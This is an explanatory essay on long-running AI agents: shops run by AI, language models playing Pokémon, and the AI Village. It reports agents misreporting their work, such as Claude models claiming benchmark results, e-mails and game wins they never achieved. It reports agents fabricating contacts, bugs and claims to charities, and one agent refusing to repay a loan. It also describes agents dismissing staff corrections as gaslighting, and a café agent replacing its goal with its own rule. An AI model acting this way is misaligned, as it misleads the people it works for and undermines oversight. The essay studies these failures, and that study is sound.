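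Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) gives a barista's account of how Mona noticed over the summer that unsold pastries were going in the bin and stopped ordering all pastries and fresh food. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and lunchtime customers walked out. Mona had replaced its goal of making money with the narrower goal of wasting nothing, and kept to it for months while sales fell. The agent in MerchantBench that kept removing products from its shop made a similar mistake.

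Andon Labs has also moved Mona to an OpenAI model. Based on the barista's dates, the ban on fresh food probably began under Gemini. If so, the new model kept the policy. Changing the model doesn't remove bad decisions that remain in the notes and standing orders.

### One firm's evidence, and a start-up outside it

Nearly everything known about the stations, and most of what is known about how the two shops work internally, comes from Andon Labs, which chooses the episodes it publishes. In September 2026 it launched Pion, a commercial platform on which agents run companies. *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises* reports its claim that both shops improved as newer models arrived. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except marketing. Andon Labs can benefit from reporting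 odd failures, which bring publicity, and steady improvement, which helps sell its software, but a long stretch of uneventful competence is likely to go unreported.

Outsiders can check part of the record. The stations broadcast in public, and a reader of The SWLing Post complained that Grok's station kept playing the same two-minute version of "Yesterday". Screens in the San Francisco store show its sales to the dollar, and the reporters who visited both shops found few customers. Outsiders cannot see how often staff corrected an agent before anything went wrong.

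The journalist Evan Ratliff tried something similar without Andon Labs in 2025. He told Scientific American that he founded a start-up, HurumoAI, in which he was the only human and agents filled every other role, including those of his co-founders. The agents designed a logo, built a website and eventually released their own AI service, according to Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025). Most of the stations' sponsorship deals produced less than that. But Ratliff was directing the agents, as Futurism points out, so HurumoAI is weak evidence of whether agents can keep to a goal by themselves. He was also making a podcast about the company, which gave him a reason to prefer a good story.

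His interview with Clearer Thinking covers two practical problems. Agents need triggers to start work and conditions for stopping, and their memory can mislead them when it is a growing log of what they have said and done. A detail that an agent invents about itself becomes part of its biography, and a stranger who pretends to know the agent may be able to add a shared history in the same way. Claudius's notes about its imaginary meeting with Anthropic's security team had the same flaw, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to Andon Labs' software.

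## Language models playing Pokémon

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue, two nearly identical Game Boy games from 1996, have a clear ending. Running a shop or a radio station does not, so observers can disagree about how well an agent is doing it. In the games, the player walks from town to town, catches and trains creatures, and wins a badge from each of eight gym leaders. The player then crosses a last cave, Victory Road, and battles the Elite Four and the Champion.

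In early 2025, David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red on Twitch. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, started a similar stream for Gemini that March, and OpenAI's models soon played too.

### Why a children's game tests coherence

Each step of playing Pokémon is easy. The agent presses a few buttons, looks at the new screen and decides what to press next. But most agents need tens of thousands of decisions to finish, and they have to keep track of where they have been and what they are looking for throughout. Julian Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025) gives 26 hours as the average human time for the whole game and estimates that Claude took about 40 hours for every 10,000 actions.

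The game is also forgiving. If all the player's creatures faint, the player "blacks out", loses half their money and reappears at the last Pokémon Center they visited, where the creatures recover. The player never loses badges. A player can ruin a game for good, for example by spending everything on failed attempts at the Safari Zone, which charges for entry, but an agent that keeps playing badly will usually make progress eventually. This makes Pokémon an easier test of goal pursuit than running a shop, where wasted money is gone. The game also sets most of the tasks and their order, so the agent rarely has to break a large goal into parts. Pokémon does clearly show how long an agent will keep doing something that isn't working.

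Bradshaw thought Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. One reader objected that children get stuck too, and recalled being unable, at eight or nine, to leave the first room, where the player has to stand on a mat and press down to exit. So many people had this problem that the designers made the mat stick out in a remake. Bradshaw replied that children try new things when they are stuck and learn more from their mistakes, but he conceded that the 26-hour figure is skewed towards people who play a lot of games. Another reader suggested streaming a six-year-old playing without help, which would be better evidence than memories of childhood.

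### What each harness supplied

The agents had very different amounts of help. Gemini's harness is the best documented, because *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025), describes it in detail. For Claude, the table combines Bradshaw's account with two from 2026: *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon*, written mostly by a friend of his, and qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The running notes *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* mention that OpenAI's o3 had an advanced custom harness like Gemini's, but do not list its parts.

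| Agent and game | Reading the screen | Maps and path-finding | Notes | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Screenshot, plus text taken from the game's memory | A navigation tool | A knowledge base, later short-term and long-term files | A second Claude |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Screenshot, plus text taken from the game's memory | A map that fills in as the agent explores, with helper agents for routes and boulder puzzles | Regular summaries and a list of goals | A second Gemini, every 25 turns |
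| o3, Red | Custom, described as like Gemini's | Not itemised | Not itemised | Not itemised |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Screenshot, zoom tool, saved images | Walkable squares highlighted | Files | None |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Screenshot only | None | Not published | Not published |

The helper agents in Gemini's harness were copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with special instructions. One worked out a route from the map, and the other planned how to push boulders onto switches. At one point Zhang removed the pictures, and the agent played about as well from text alone. Gemini's task was therefore somewhat different from Claude's, because Claude had to get much more of its information from images.

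The harnesses also kept changing. Liu notes in *Claude Plays Pokemon* that his analysis covers only the first version of Hershey's stream. Bradshaw points out in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* that Zhang adjusted Gemini's harness partway through its first run, and warns against treating the Claude and Gemini streams as a rigorous benchmark.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Mt. Moon

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it published a chart in which the model won three badges in about 35,000 actions, or roughly 140 hours at Bradshaw's rate. The public stream went less well. After a first run that was little more than a trial, the agent spent 78 hours of its second run in Mt. Moon, an early cave with a few levels and opponents. It tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten and searched solid walls for exits. It also kept taking a short route that led nowhere, because the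 correct route was longer. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* reports that it got out by finding the right ladder.

That run ended at about 35,000 actions for a different reason. The agent never worked out that it had to talk to a character named Bill before the game would continue. It walked in circles, re-entered the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken.

Hershey then gave the agent a better memory, with files that it could edit, store and archive, and its navigation improved. On the third run, after about 25 hours in Mt. Moon, the agent lost a battle and blacked out. The new memory made its next mistake harder to undo.

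### How a false note keeps a loop alive

The blackout had returned the agent to a Pokémon Center on the near side of Mt. Moon, but the agent concluded that it was on the far side. Mills reports in *The Blackout Strategy* that it promptly added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals. It also deleted its notes on the route through the cave, which it still had to cross.

After that, the agent took evidence against the note as confirmation of it. Whenever it was in Mt. Moon, it concluded that it had gone backwards and left the way it had come in. A second Claude acted as critic and was supposed to question things like why the agent kept ending up in a cave it believed it had finished. Mills reports that the critic instead strongly supported the false belief. It presumably relied on the same notes, so it had no independent way to check them.

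In Vending-Bench, agents often failed to go back to their notes. Here the agent consulted its notes, and they were wrong.

The agent also began to lose on purpose, letting all its creatures faint to escape from Mt. Moon. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes this as one of the more novel solutions Claude devised. It gets a player out of the cave but not past it, because a blackout always leads back to the last Pokémon Center visited. *On Getting Unstuck* attributes the tactic to a belief that blacking out might lead somewhere new, though its author got the highlights of Claude's past runs by asking Claude Opus 4.7, which is an unreliable way to establish what an older model was doing. Gemini sometimes used the same tactic, and Comanici and colleagues attribute this to "context poisoning", their term for misinformation about the game that has spread through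 an agent's goals and summaries.

In a public run that ended after more than 200,000 actions, Claude won three badges. The second and third come after Mt. Moon, so it did eventually get past the cave again. The loop in the second run ended when Claude found a ladder. Claude Opus 4.5 later spent weeks ignoring a key it needed, then picked it up on one trip for no apparent reason. In an early experiment by qingze, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and relied on that note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run. The instructions for later runs told the agent to treat its notes as guesses and test them again.

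So luck or a developer ended these loops, and in none of them does the agent seem to have gone back and questioned the note. Suppose that each pass through a loop has a chance *q* of producing a lucky accident. The agent then needs 1/*q* passes on average. For a person, *q* rises with each failure, because failing is itself evidence that the plan is wrong. An agent that saves its conclusion but not its failures starts every pass with the same *q*. (This is a simplification, but it helps explain how a cave with a few levels can take 78 hours.)

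Bradshaw quotes a friend's guess that Claude would have got ten times further if a person had given it some guidance once an hour. One sentence about where the agent was standing would probably have ended the Mt. Moon loop.

### How Gemini finished Pokémon Blue

Gemini 2.5 Pro became Champion on 2 May 2025, after 813 hours of play and 35 days after the stream began. Zhang was still developing the harness during that run. He then kept it fixed for a second run, which took 406.5 hours, half as long. Some accounts disagree about when the second run began because Zhang started it on 17 May and restarted it on 22 May, when Claude's stream relaunched with a new model, according to *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his own description of the project. The number of actions fell by about two-thirds, from about 106,500 to 36,801. The harness, the model version and the instructions had all changed, so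 comparing the two runs can't show which change made the difference.

Comanici and colleagues credit the agent with "remarkable long-term task coherence", and some of their examples support this. In one run, the agent lost to Misty, a gym leader who uses water creatures. It showed the persistence Soares describes by spending more than 24 hours training two creatures strong against water, then going back and beating her. Another time, the agent got stuck on a slope because the harness could not press buttons fast enough for it to walk away. After four hours of failed attempts, it used a move that flies the player to another town. No walkthrough could have helped, because the trap doesn't exist in the normal game.

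The same agent spent many hours looking for Tea, an item that does not exist in Pokémon Blue. A thirsty guard blocks one of the game's roads, and the player has to buy him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the player brings him Tea instead. Gemini had evidently learned the remake's version, and it also tried to give him the Tea. For the second run, Zhang told the agent to play like a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. Some of these mistakes disappeared, though Comanici and colleagues think the instruction may also have deprived the agent of useful knowledge.

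Gemini's best-known breakdown is its "panic". When its Pokémon were low on health or moves, the agent kept repeating in its reasoning that it had to heal them or escape at once. Its reasoning also got worse, and for stretches of play it stopped using the path-finding helper, which was often the best way out. This happened often enough for people in the Twitch chat to recognise it.

The cause of the worse play is less clear. The repeated alarms may have crowded out everything else, as the emergency notes did for Andon Labs' chief-executive agent. But creatures also run low on health in the hardest parts of the game, where the agent would probably have played worse anyway. One could test this by giving the agent the same easy maze twice, once with a healthy team and once with a weak one.

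Comanici and colleagues also noticed that the agent began to favour repeating past actions over making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. The model could accept more than a million tokens, so this happened at a small fraction of its limit. They call the observation anecdotal, and it comes from watching one agent.

### From Gemini 2.5 to Claude Fable 5

| Model | Game | Finished | Hours | Actions or turns | Help |
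|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | May 2025 | 813 | about 106,500 | Extensive, changed during the run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | June 2025 | 406.5 | 36,801 | Extensive, fixed |
| o3 | Red | mid-2025 | about 388 | about 18,000 | Extensive |
| GPT-5 | Red | August 2025 | – | 6,470 | Not itemised |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | by December 2025 | – | 24,178 | Same harness as Gemini 2.5 Pro's run |
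| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | May 2026 | 325 | – | Light |
| GPT-5.5 | FireRed | 2026 | about 51 | – | Extensive |
| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | 2026 | just over 50 | – | Screenshots only |

The actions column is nearly useless for comparing companies, because one harness may count each button press as an action while another counts a whole sequence as one. The number of actions also depends on strategy. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* notes that GPT-5 trained one very strong creature and neglected the other five, a tactic that is popular with children and removes much of the planning.

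The Crystal result is more informative. *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes how Zhang ran the two models side by side in the same harness. Crystal is a longer game, with 16 badges. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with "Operation Zombie Phoenix"* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 and defeated the hidden final opponent in a seven-hour battle, while Gemini 2.5 Pro won four. According to 前沿哨所's *AI Agent Showdown* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro never lost a battle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in loops in places such as a lighthouse.

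The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because there was only one run of each model. AIgazine's *Gemini 3 Pro Beats Pokémon Crystal in 24,178 Turns* reports that the older model also finished, after 42,108 turns, which cannot be right if it won only four badges. Quantum Zeitgeist estimates the newer model's advantage as at least twofold and perhaps eightfold, a range that makes more sense if the older model never finished. Still, 16 badges to four in the same harness is hard to explain without a real difference between the models.

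On Hershey's stream, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, initially got no further than 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic had advertised its better memory. Opus 4.5 got much further but spent most of its time in two buildings. It spent just over 50,000 steps in an office block where it needed a key that was lying on the floor, because it treated objects on the ground as worthless and often failed to see them at all. It then took 112,000 steps to get through a mansion, because it couldn't work out which switches opened which barriers and kept saving wrong information about them. *A Year Late* gives step counts for four stretches of this run, and the two buildings account for 81% of the total of about 199,000.

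Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. Its apparent improvement over Opus 4.5, more than sixfold, depends heavily on when Opus 4.5 happened to pick up a key. A single false belief can change the length of a run by 50,000 steps.

Opus 4.6 then stayed in Victory Road for months. It had to push boulders onto switches, and *A Year Late* says that it couldn't see the switches. If so, this was a failure of perception and not a coherence breakdown. A reader who had watched the stream disagreed, saying that the agent could see that one square looked different but kept dismissing it as decoration. According to this reader, the agent also saved a note on what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. If this account is right, some of the months in Victory Road were due to a memory failure.

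Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches, and it was quicker to try something else when stuck, though this also wasted time when it left caves it could have solved and wandered off to other tasks. It also got lucky when a full bag led it to throw away the item that teaches the move Dig. Earlier Claude models had often used Dig to leave a cave when confused, which reset the puzzles inside.

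Note-taking improved across these models too. According to Anthropic figures quoted by qingze, after 14,000 steps Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 note files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar creatures, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had earned three badges.

### Did the model improve, or the harness?

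By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had finished their games, while Claude Opus 4 was still looking for its fourth badge after about 380 hours. *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* attributes most of the gap between Gemini and Claude to the harness and expects that Opus 4 could have won with an advanced one. *Research Notes* started Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 from the same basic Claude harness and similarly concluded that performance depends heavily on an agent's tools.

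After Gemini's first victory, the stream continued and the agent got lost in Mt. Moon. It had already explored the cave, so its map no longer showed unexplored areas to lead it in the right direction. The map had guided some of the earlier exploration that looked purposeful.

But a good harness wasn't enough. Comanici and colleagues ran the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same harness, and it progressed much more slowly and often failed to find even simple paths. More help wasn't always better, either. The critics in both streams were meant to catch errors but sometimes reinforced them, much as Seymour Cash came to agree with Claudius. By the time Opus 4.7 won, Hershey had removed Claude's critic, but he had also added a zoom tool and let the agent press more buttons at once. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* calls Claude's stream the best test of the underlying models because its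 harness helps less than most. That is reasonable, though nobody seems to have run the older Claude models in the newer harness.

The dispute bears on safety. A reader of the notes on Gemini's victory argued that developers will get long tasks done by removing one narrow obstacle after another. If so, the agent's apparent persistence on one task wouldn't carry over to other goals, including dangerous ones. The automatic reminders in Vending-Bench suggest the same reply to Soares.

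Later results count against it. Zhang gradually removed Gemini's aids, and in early 2026 Gemini finished Blue without the ready-made map, the path-finding helper or the boulder helper, though it could still write its own path-finding programs. Then Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, with "a minimal, vision-only harness". If that is accurate, models could now finish these games without most of the help that Gemini had needed a year earlier.

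The Fable 5 claim is hard to check because Anthropic published only two short, edited videos, one of which it quickly took down, and gave no step count or number of attempts. So qingze built a similar harness, with only screenshots, buttons, summaries and notes. Fable 5 won its first badge in 1,785 turns at a cost of $65.40. The whole session of 2,000 turns took 6 hours 45 minutes, so the badge took about six hours. Eight badges at that pace would take 48 hours, which makes Anthropic's 50 hours plausible, although earlier agents lost most of their time in the later caves and buildings.

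### Models that have read the walkthrough

Then qingze read the agent's reasoning. The agent had instructions not to rely on anything it remembered about Pokémon games, but at turn 78 it wrote that its rival was about to choose Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It had also saved a plan naming the city to visit, the person to talk to and the parcel to collect, 141 turns before it received the parcel.

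Pokémon is one of the most thoroughly documented games, and every recent model has been trained on text about it. According to *A Year Late*, the first Gemini run got much further than Claude 3.5 simply because it recalled which tree to cut down to leave one city. Newer models may also have trained on text about earlier AI runs. The notes on Gemini's victory include this suspicion about Fable 5, but not enough evidence to settle it. Prior knowledge complicates comparisons even in the Crystal race, because two models in the same harness can recall different amounts about the game.

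A model's prior knowledge of Pokémon makes its successes weaker evidence of planning. An agent that already knows the plot doesn't have to work out its next goal, which is a large part of what makes a long task hard. It still has to keep track of its position, notice when it has failed, and solve puzzles whose solutions it can't recall.

Most of the breakdowns are more striking because the models already knew about Pokémon. Opus 4.5 spent weeks looking for a key in an office block, although it had presumably read walkthroughs of the game. The Tea incident is the exception, because the agent's knowledge of Pokémon caused its false belief.

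## The AI Village

The AI Village puts models from rival companies into one group chat and gives them goals that have no walkthrough, such as reducing global poverty. Pokémon agents, by contrast, play alone in a game that thousands of walkthroughs explain. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit organisation Sage, has run the Village in public every weekday since April 2025. Anyone can watch the agents live or read their past messages and notes, so outsiders can check far more of what happened there than in Andon Labs' shops.

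### Computers, notes and a shared chat

Each agent has its own Linux computer, an e-mail account and internet access. In *How the AI Village works*, Adam Binksmith describes the harness he directs. At each step, the agent sees a screenshot and picks one action, such as clicking at a set of coordinates or posting in the chat. About every 40 actions, the agent adds whatever it wants to keep to the end of its notes and starts a fresh session. When the notes grow too long, it has to condense them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, so some agents have been on a single run for more than a year.

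The harness includes the notes in every prompt, so agents can't fail to reread them, as agents in Vending-Bench often did. But each rewrite can damage the notes. Christine Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, noticed in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that after enough rewrites only the conclusions remain, without the doubts that came with them.

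The Village opened with four models, which Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* lists as GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran for two hours a day. According to AI Digest's timeline, this rose to three hours in July 2025, four in October and eight by July 2026. In August 2026, the project's blog, AI Village, reported 27 agents, each a different model, and 11 more in a side village.

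At first, any viewer could write in the chat. Visitors helped stuck agents, sent them on odd errands and sometimes trolled them. Binksmith says the chat stayed open to viewers until August 2025, but Shoshannah Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the team closed it partway through a goal that ended in mid-July. Since then, agents in the main Village have had little human help. Staff announce each goal, put a reminder of it in the prompt and, according to Binksmith, send perhaps one to four steering messages a week.

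### What the agents achieved

Tekofsky counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December 2025. The table lists some of the main goals from 2025 and 2026.

| Goal | When | Result | Visitors in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | April–May 2025 | $1,984 | Yes |
| Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people | May–June 2025 | 23 people came | Yes |
| Run the most profitable merchandise store | June–July 2025 | About $200 in sales | For part of it |
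| Run a human-subjects experiment | September 2025 | 39 responses, no experimental conditions | No |
| Reduce global poverty | October 2025 | A website for checking eligibility for benefits | No |
| Raise money for charity again | April 2026 | $510 | No |
| Maximise an individual goal | July–November 2026 | Varied by agent | No |

The event took place in Dolores Park in San Francisco, where the audience heard an interactive story written by the agents. Claude Opus 4 won the merchandise competition with a profit of $126, against about $40 for its competitors. That leaves very little of the $200 for printing shirts, so the $200 may be profit. Tekofsky counts these sales among the nearly autonomous achievements, although visitors could still write in the chat for part of the competition and the customers were often Village viewers.

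She also reports that, in a few experiments, a single agent given one of the Village's goals was typically about as effective as the whole group.

### A study without an experiment

On 8 September 2025, the agents got two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on people. They chose to study how much people trust AI recommendations. Claude Opus 4.1 planned a design with three factors and 18 conditions (3 × 3 × 2). Each condition had five scenarios, so the study needed 90 versions of its material. Opus 4.1 calculated that it also needed 126 participants, or seven per condition.

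In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky thought this was a good design, but it was far beyond the agents' means. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented experimental rooms and time slots for it. After the agents had spent four days planning, a staff member told them to run something they could manage with a computer and the internet. Staff also stopped them from promising participants payment, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which existed.

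The agents then lost an hour to Google Forms whose links wouldn't open. They moved to another service, which accepted only ten responses until staff paid for an upgrade. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* lists the sites where recruitment failed, several because the agents couldn't pass tests meant to block bots. Email and Twitter, which staff had suggested, worked best, and the agents ended up with 39 responses.

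On the last day, Opus 4.1 exported the data and found no experimental conditions in it. The survey had asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year to sort people into groups, but no agent had built the sorting, so the planned comparison was impossible.

None of the missing work was hard for a model that could plan a factorial design. The agents could also have caught the omission early, because Opus 4.1, 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all tried the survey themselves. Opus 4.1 analysed those three test responses and worried that the sample was biased, without noticing that it had nothing to compare. By then the practical problem was getting people to answer, and the number of answers seems to have taken the place of the question. Too few people responded partly because websites blocked the agents, but no website was to blame for the missing conditions. (Even with the sorting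 in place, 39 people would have left about two per condition.)

Two other agents, o3 and GPT-5, were busy throughout but did not help at all. o3 spent nearly the whole period logging 26 supposed software bugs, and GPT-5 mostly assisted it. o3 said the biggest bug was that Google Drive links stop working the sixth time someone uses them. Tekofsky suspects that agents were garbling the links when they shortened their notes, and that o3 made up the detail about the sixth use. Kozobarich quotes a later agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on agents' general tendency to drift towards "locally-sensible actions that are globally thesis-inconsistent".

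### How the models differed

o3 left its assigned goals for spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks, and relied on things it did not have, including a budget and a phone for calling venues. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, suggests how this happened. When o3 couldn't find real data, it filled the gap with a plausible placeholder, and after its notes had been through a few rewritings nothing marked the placeholder as fake. Her team gave agents empty notes and asked them to set up a website, and o3 invented an entire person, Alex Doe, to be its subject. So the inventing, at least, didn't depend on o3's history in the Village. AI Digest eventually retired it for repeatedly spreading false information.

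Gemini 2.5 Pro misclicked buttons and concluded that its computer was broken. It logged each error in its notes, which made the next misclick look like another system fault. During the merchandise competition it never managed to list a product, and it published a plea for help from "a Trapped AI". According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents later couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. Kozobarich and Horwitz write in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* that Binksmith explained to the newer Gemini 3 Pro that such bugs were mostly its own mistakes. It asked for a human to test them, and when the evidence went against it, it wrote in its notes that it had disproved the bugs itself. Like Claudius after April Fool's Day, it reached the right conclusion but recorded a false account of how it had done so.

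Claude models led on nearly every goal, but they also claimed successes they hadn't achieved. Opus 4 reported completing more than 50 benchmark tests after doing a fraction of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed e-mails and landing pages for its store until a fan wrote to say that none of them existed. Opus 4.1 said it was winning at Mahjongg, a tile-matching game, when it hadn't matched any pairs. AI Digest's timeline still lists Opus 4.1 as the likely winner of that week's games for finishing Mahjongg. A Claude model wrote that summary, and AI Digest warns that such summaries may contain errors. For many of the Village's goals, the timeline is the only published account.

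Some agents in the Village have also been confused about their identity. Early agents occasionally planned to attend events in person. *The Best Lack All Conviction* reports that in November 2025 the Claude models had trouble telling one another apart, and that Haiku 4.5 introduced itself as a newcomer on a day when Opus 4.5 was the one who had joined. By the end of the year, agents more often assumed that they were in a test or a simulation. That belief was correct in Vending-Bench, but the Village agents were sending e-mails to real people.

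Each model in the Village has only one agent and one set of notes, so a lasting habit could come from the notes rather than the model. The test with empty notes is one of the few attempts to separate the two causes. AI Digest also ran a second Opus 4.5 in a different harness for four months, and Binksmith's team noticed no major difference in competence between the two agents.

### How AI Digest counted false claims

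In November 2025, Tekofsky had run 16 models and had not seen any agent state in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. Her team later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for cases where an agent stated that it would make something up and then did. They found 64, or about one in 1,700. In these cases, the agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken.

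This method finds only the fabrications that an agent announces. In two weeks that autumn, four Claude agents tried to send about 300 e-mails to charities and games journalists. Most of the e-mails (more than 150) contained false claims, and Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive behind them. Only a few dozen e-mails reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. The summaries are another weakness. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a smaller model writes Gemini's summaries in its own style, so the summaries may add or hide an intention.

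The e-mails don't show that Claude models are less honest than the others. GPT-5 made the same kind of claims as the Claude models in its seven e-mails. Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven were truthful, but Tekofsky noticed that in one of the two campaigns the Claude agents took about five to ten messages to depart from the facts, so Gemini may have sent too few e-mails for the same thing to happen.

### More capable agents and a smaller fundraiser

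Tekofsky concludes that the agents of late 2025 did much better than those from the spring. GPT-5.2 hadn't shown o3's habits, and Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without expressing distress. Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament to 3.7 Sonnet's 8, and made 18 exhibits to Sonnet's 8 for a museum of the Village's first year. This comparison is fairer than most because the two worked on the same goals at the same time, but output counts are weak evidence of quality.

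New agents also arrive without old notes. In late November 2025, the agents' goal was to write a blog, but according to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, most of them followed o3 into repairing software left over from October's poverty goal. Opus 4.5, which had just joined, kept answering its blog readers. It was the newest model, but it also had no notes about the October software to distract it.

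*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the second fundraiser, in April 2026, brought in $510, about a quarter of the first year's total, although the agents now produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to the audience. In 2025, most donations came from people following the agents' progress, and viewers could talk to the agents and help them. In 2026, the chat was closed, fewer people were excited to watch, and an AI raising money was less of a novelty. The agents also had to ask staff before contacting any stranger, a rule AI Digest had introduced after agents repeatedly overestimated how much people would value hearing from them.

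These differences prevent a direct comparison of the two totals. A fair test would run the old and new models at the same time with audiences of the same size, but donations would still partly measure how entertaining the agents were.

The agents seem to have caused some of the shortfall themselves. They directed most of their promotion at other AIs, which had no money to give. On one small blogging platform for agents, a Claude Opus model wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich found that the agents put more effort into proving that the donation links were genuine than into reaching donors. Less capable models had made the same substitution in the September study.

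The agents were also trying to beat the wrong figure. According to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026), they took the previous year's total to be $232, based on a single fundraising page, and celebrated when they passed it. Binksmith corrected them on the thirteenth day.

### How one agent's error becomes everyone's

The shared error that wasted the most time in 2025 began when o3, while organising the park event, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. The other agents accepted it, and every agent lost more than eight hours.

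The e-mails to charities show the process in more detail. The charity Heifer International had sent rejections to two Claude agents, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined their benefits website but had "validated" it by replying, and called this social proof. Successive e-mails exaggerated the claim until Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the website globally. Opus 4.1's notes contained both its own rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim, but it seems never to have compared them.

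Agreement between agents is good evidence only if they checked separately. Suppose one agent's report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by *r*. If *n* agents each check the claim separately, their reports together multiply the odds by *r*ⁿ. This is an idealisation, since agents running on similar models can make the same mistake separately. If one agent checked and the rest read its message, the factor is still *r*, however many repeat it. In a shared chat, nearly every agent has read the message. The overnight exchanges between Claudius and Seymour Cash had the same weakness with only two agents.

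A false consensus can also survive correction by people. Kozobarich describes agents who spent a day searching for a document they had made up. When staff told them it had never existed, the agents took this for gaslighting, and one of them later recorded the episode as the moment they chose to trust their shared experience over official statements. They treated the logs of their search as proof that the document existed.

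A confident message can also lead agents to abandon true beliefs. In a role-playing game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the logs with the time of the message. Even so, by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its records, and the agent that had first spotted the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

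In August 2026, an interpretation shared between agents may have changed how one of them handled its debts. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed 5,000 units of play money on a prediction market and "Bet It All on Tennis", according to the headline of a post listed in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a reconstruction from the public recordings by the viewer floomf2653, shows Opus 4.6 considering selling its bets at a loss to repay the lender. Then someone hacked its account. GLM-5.2, an agent whose goal concerned the well-being of AIs, told the chat that the people asking for repayment were running a coordinated pressure campaign. Half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its notes from ignoring all spam to ignoring all pressure about the loan. The next day it refused to repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount.

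Meanwhile, Opus 4.5 found a message in its own outbox passing on a request to pay the lender. The message contradicted the story the agents had settled on, so the model concluded that someone had impersonated it.

The timing supports floomf2653's view that GLM-5.2's warning led to the refusal, but Opus 4.6 gave the simpler reason that repaying would contradict its goal of increasing its balance. If that was the reason, Opus 4.6 broke a promise to pursue its assigned goal, and the refusal would be bad conduct but not a coherence breakdown.

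### How the agents talked Gemini out of its adversary

By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was documenting attacks by a "hostile, intelligent adversary" that it believed was operating through its computer. On 22 June, staff asked the other agents to help it and let them take over its machine. They told it not to dismantle its firewall and suggested two simple network tests, fetching a web page and simulating the installation of a program. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that both worked and that Gemini retracted its theory. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that Gemini changed its mind in nine minutes.

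Gemini's notes still contained the correction a week later. Gemini accepted the Village's goals again but was no better at achieving them. It now blamed ordinary bugs instead of an enemy.

The critic in Claude's Pokémon harness had endorsed the agent's false belief, presumably because it relied on the same notes. These helpers had their own notes and proposed tests that could have proved either side wrong. But the recovery still depended on staff noticing the problem and assigning every other agent to it.

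### Four months of individual goals

On 6 July 2026, AI Digest gave each of 22 agents a separate goal and told them to maximise it. The experiment was planned to last up to five weeks but ran until 6 November, for 742 hours. The main account is AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026), a summary written by Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Claude Opus 5 disproved about 480 mathematical conjectures after a person moved it from word puzzles to mathematics in July. It disproved at least 30 before the first one written by people and refereed by a journal, and many of those were presumably easy. But Opus 5 kept to the work for more than three months and publicly withdrew results that failed, 15 of them by another agent's count. It didn't reliably remember what it had already proved. By mid-October, an automatic check for duplicates had stopped it 46 times from working on something already on its list.

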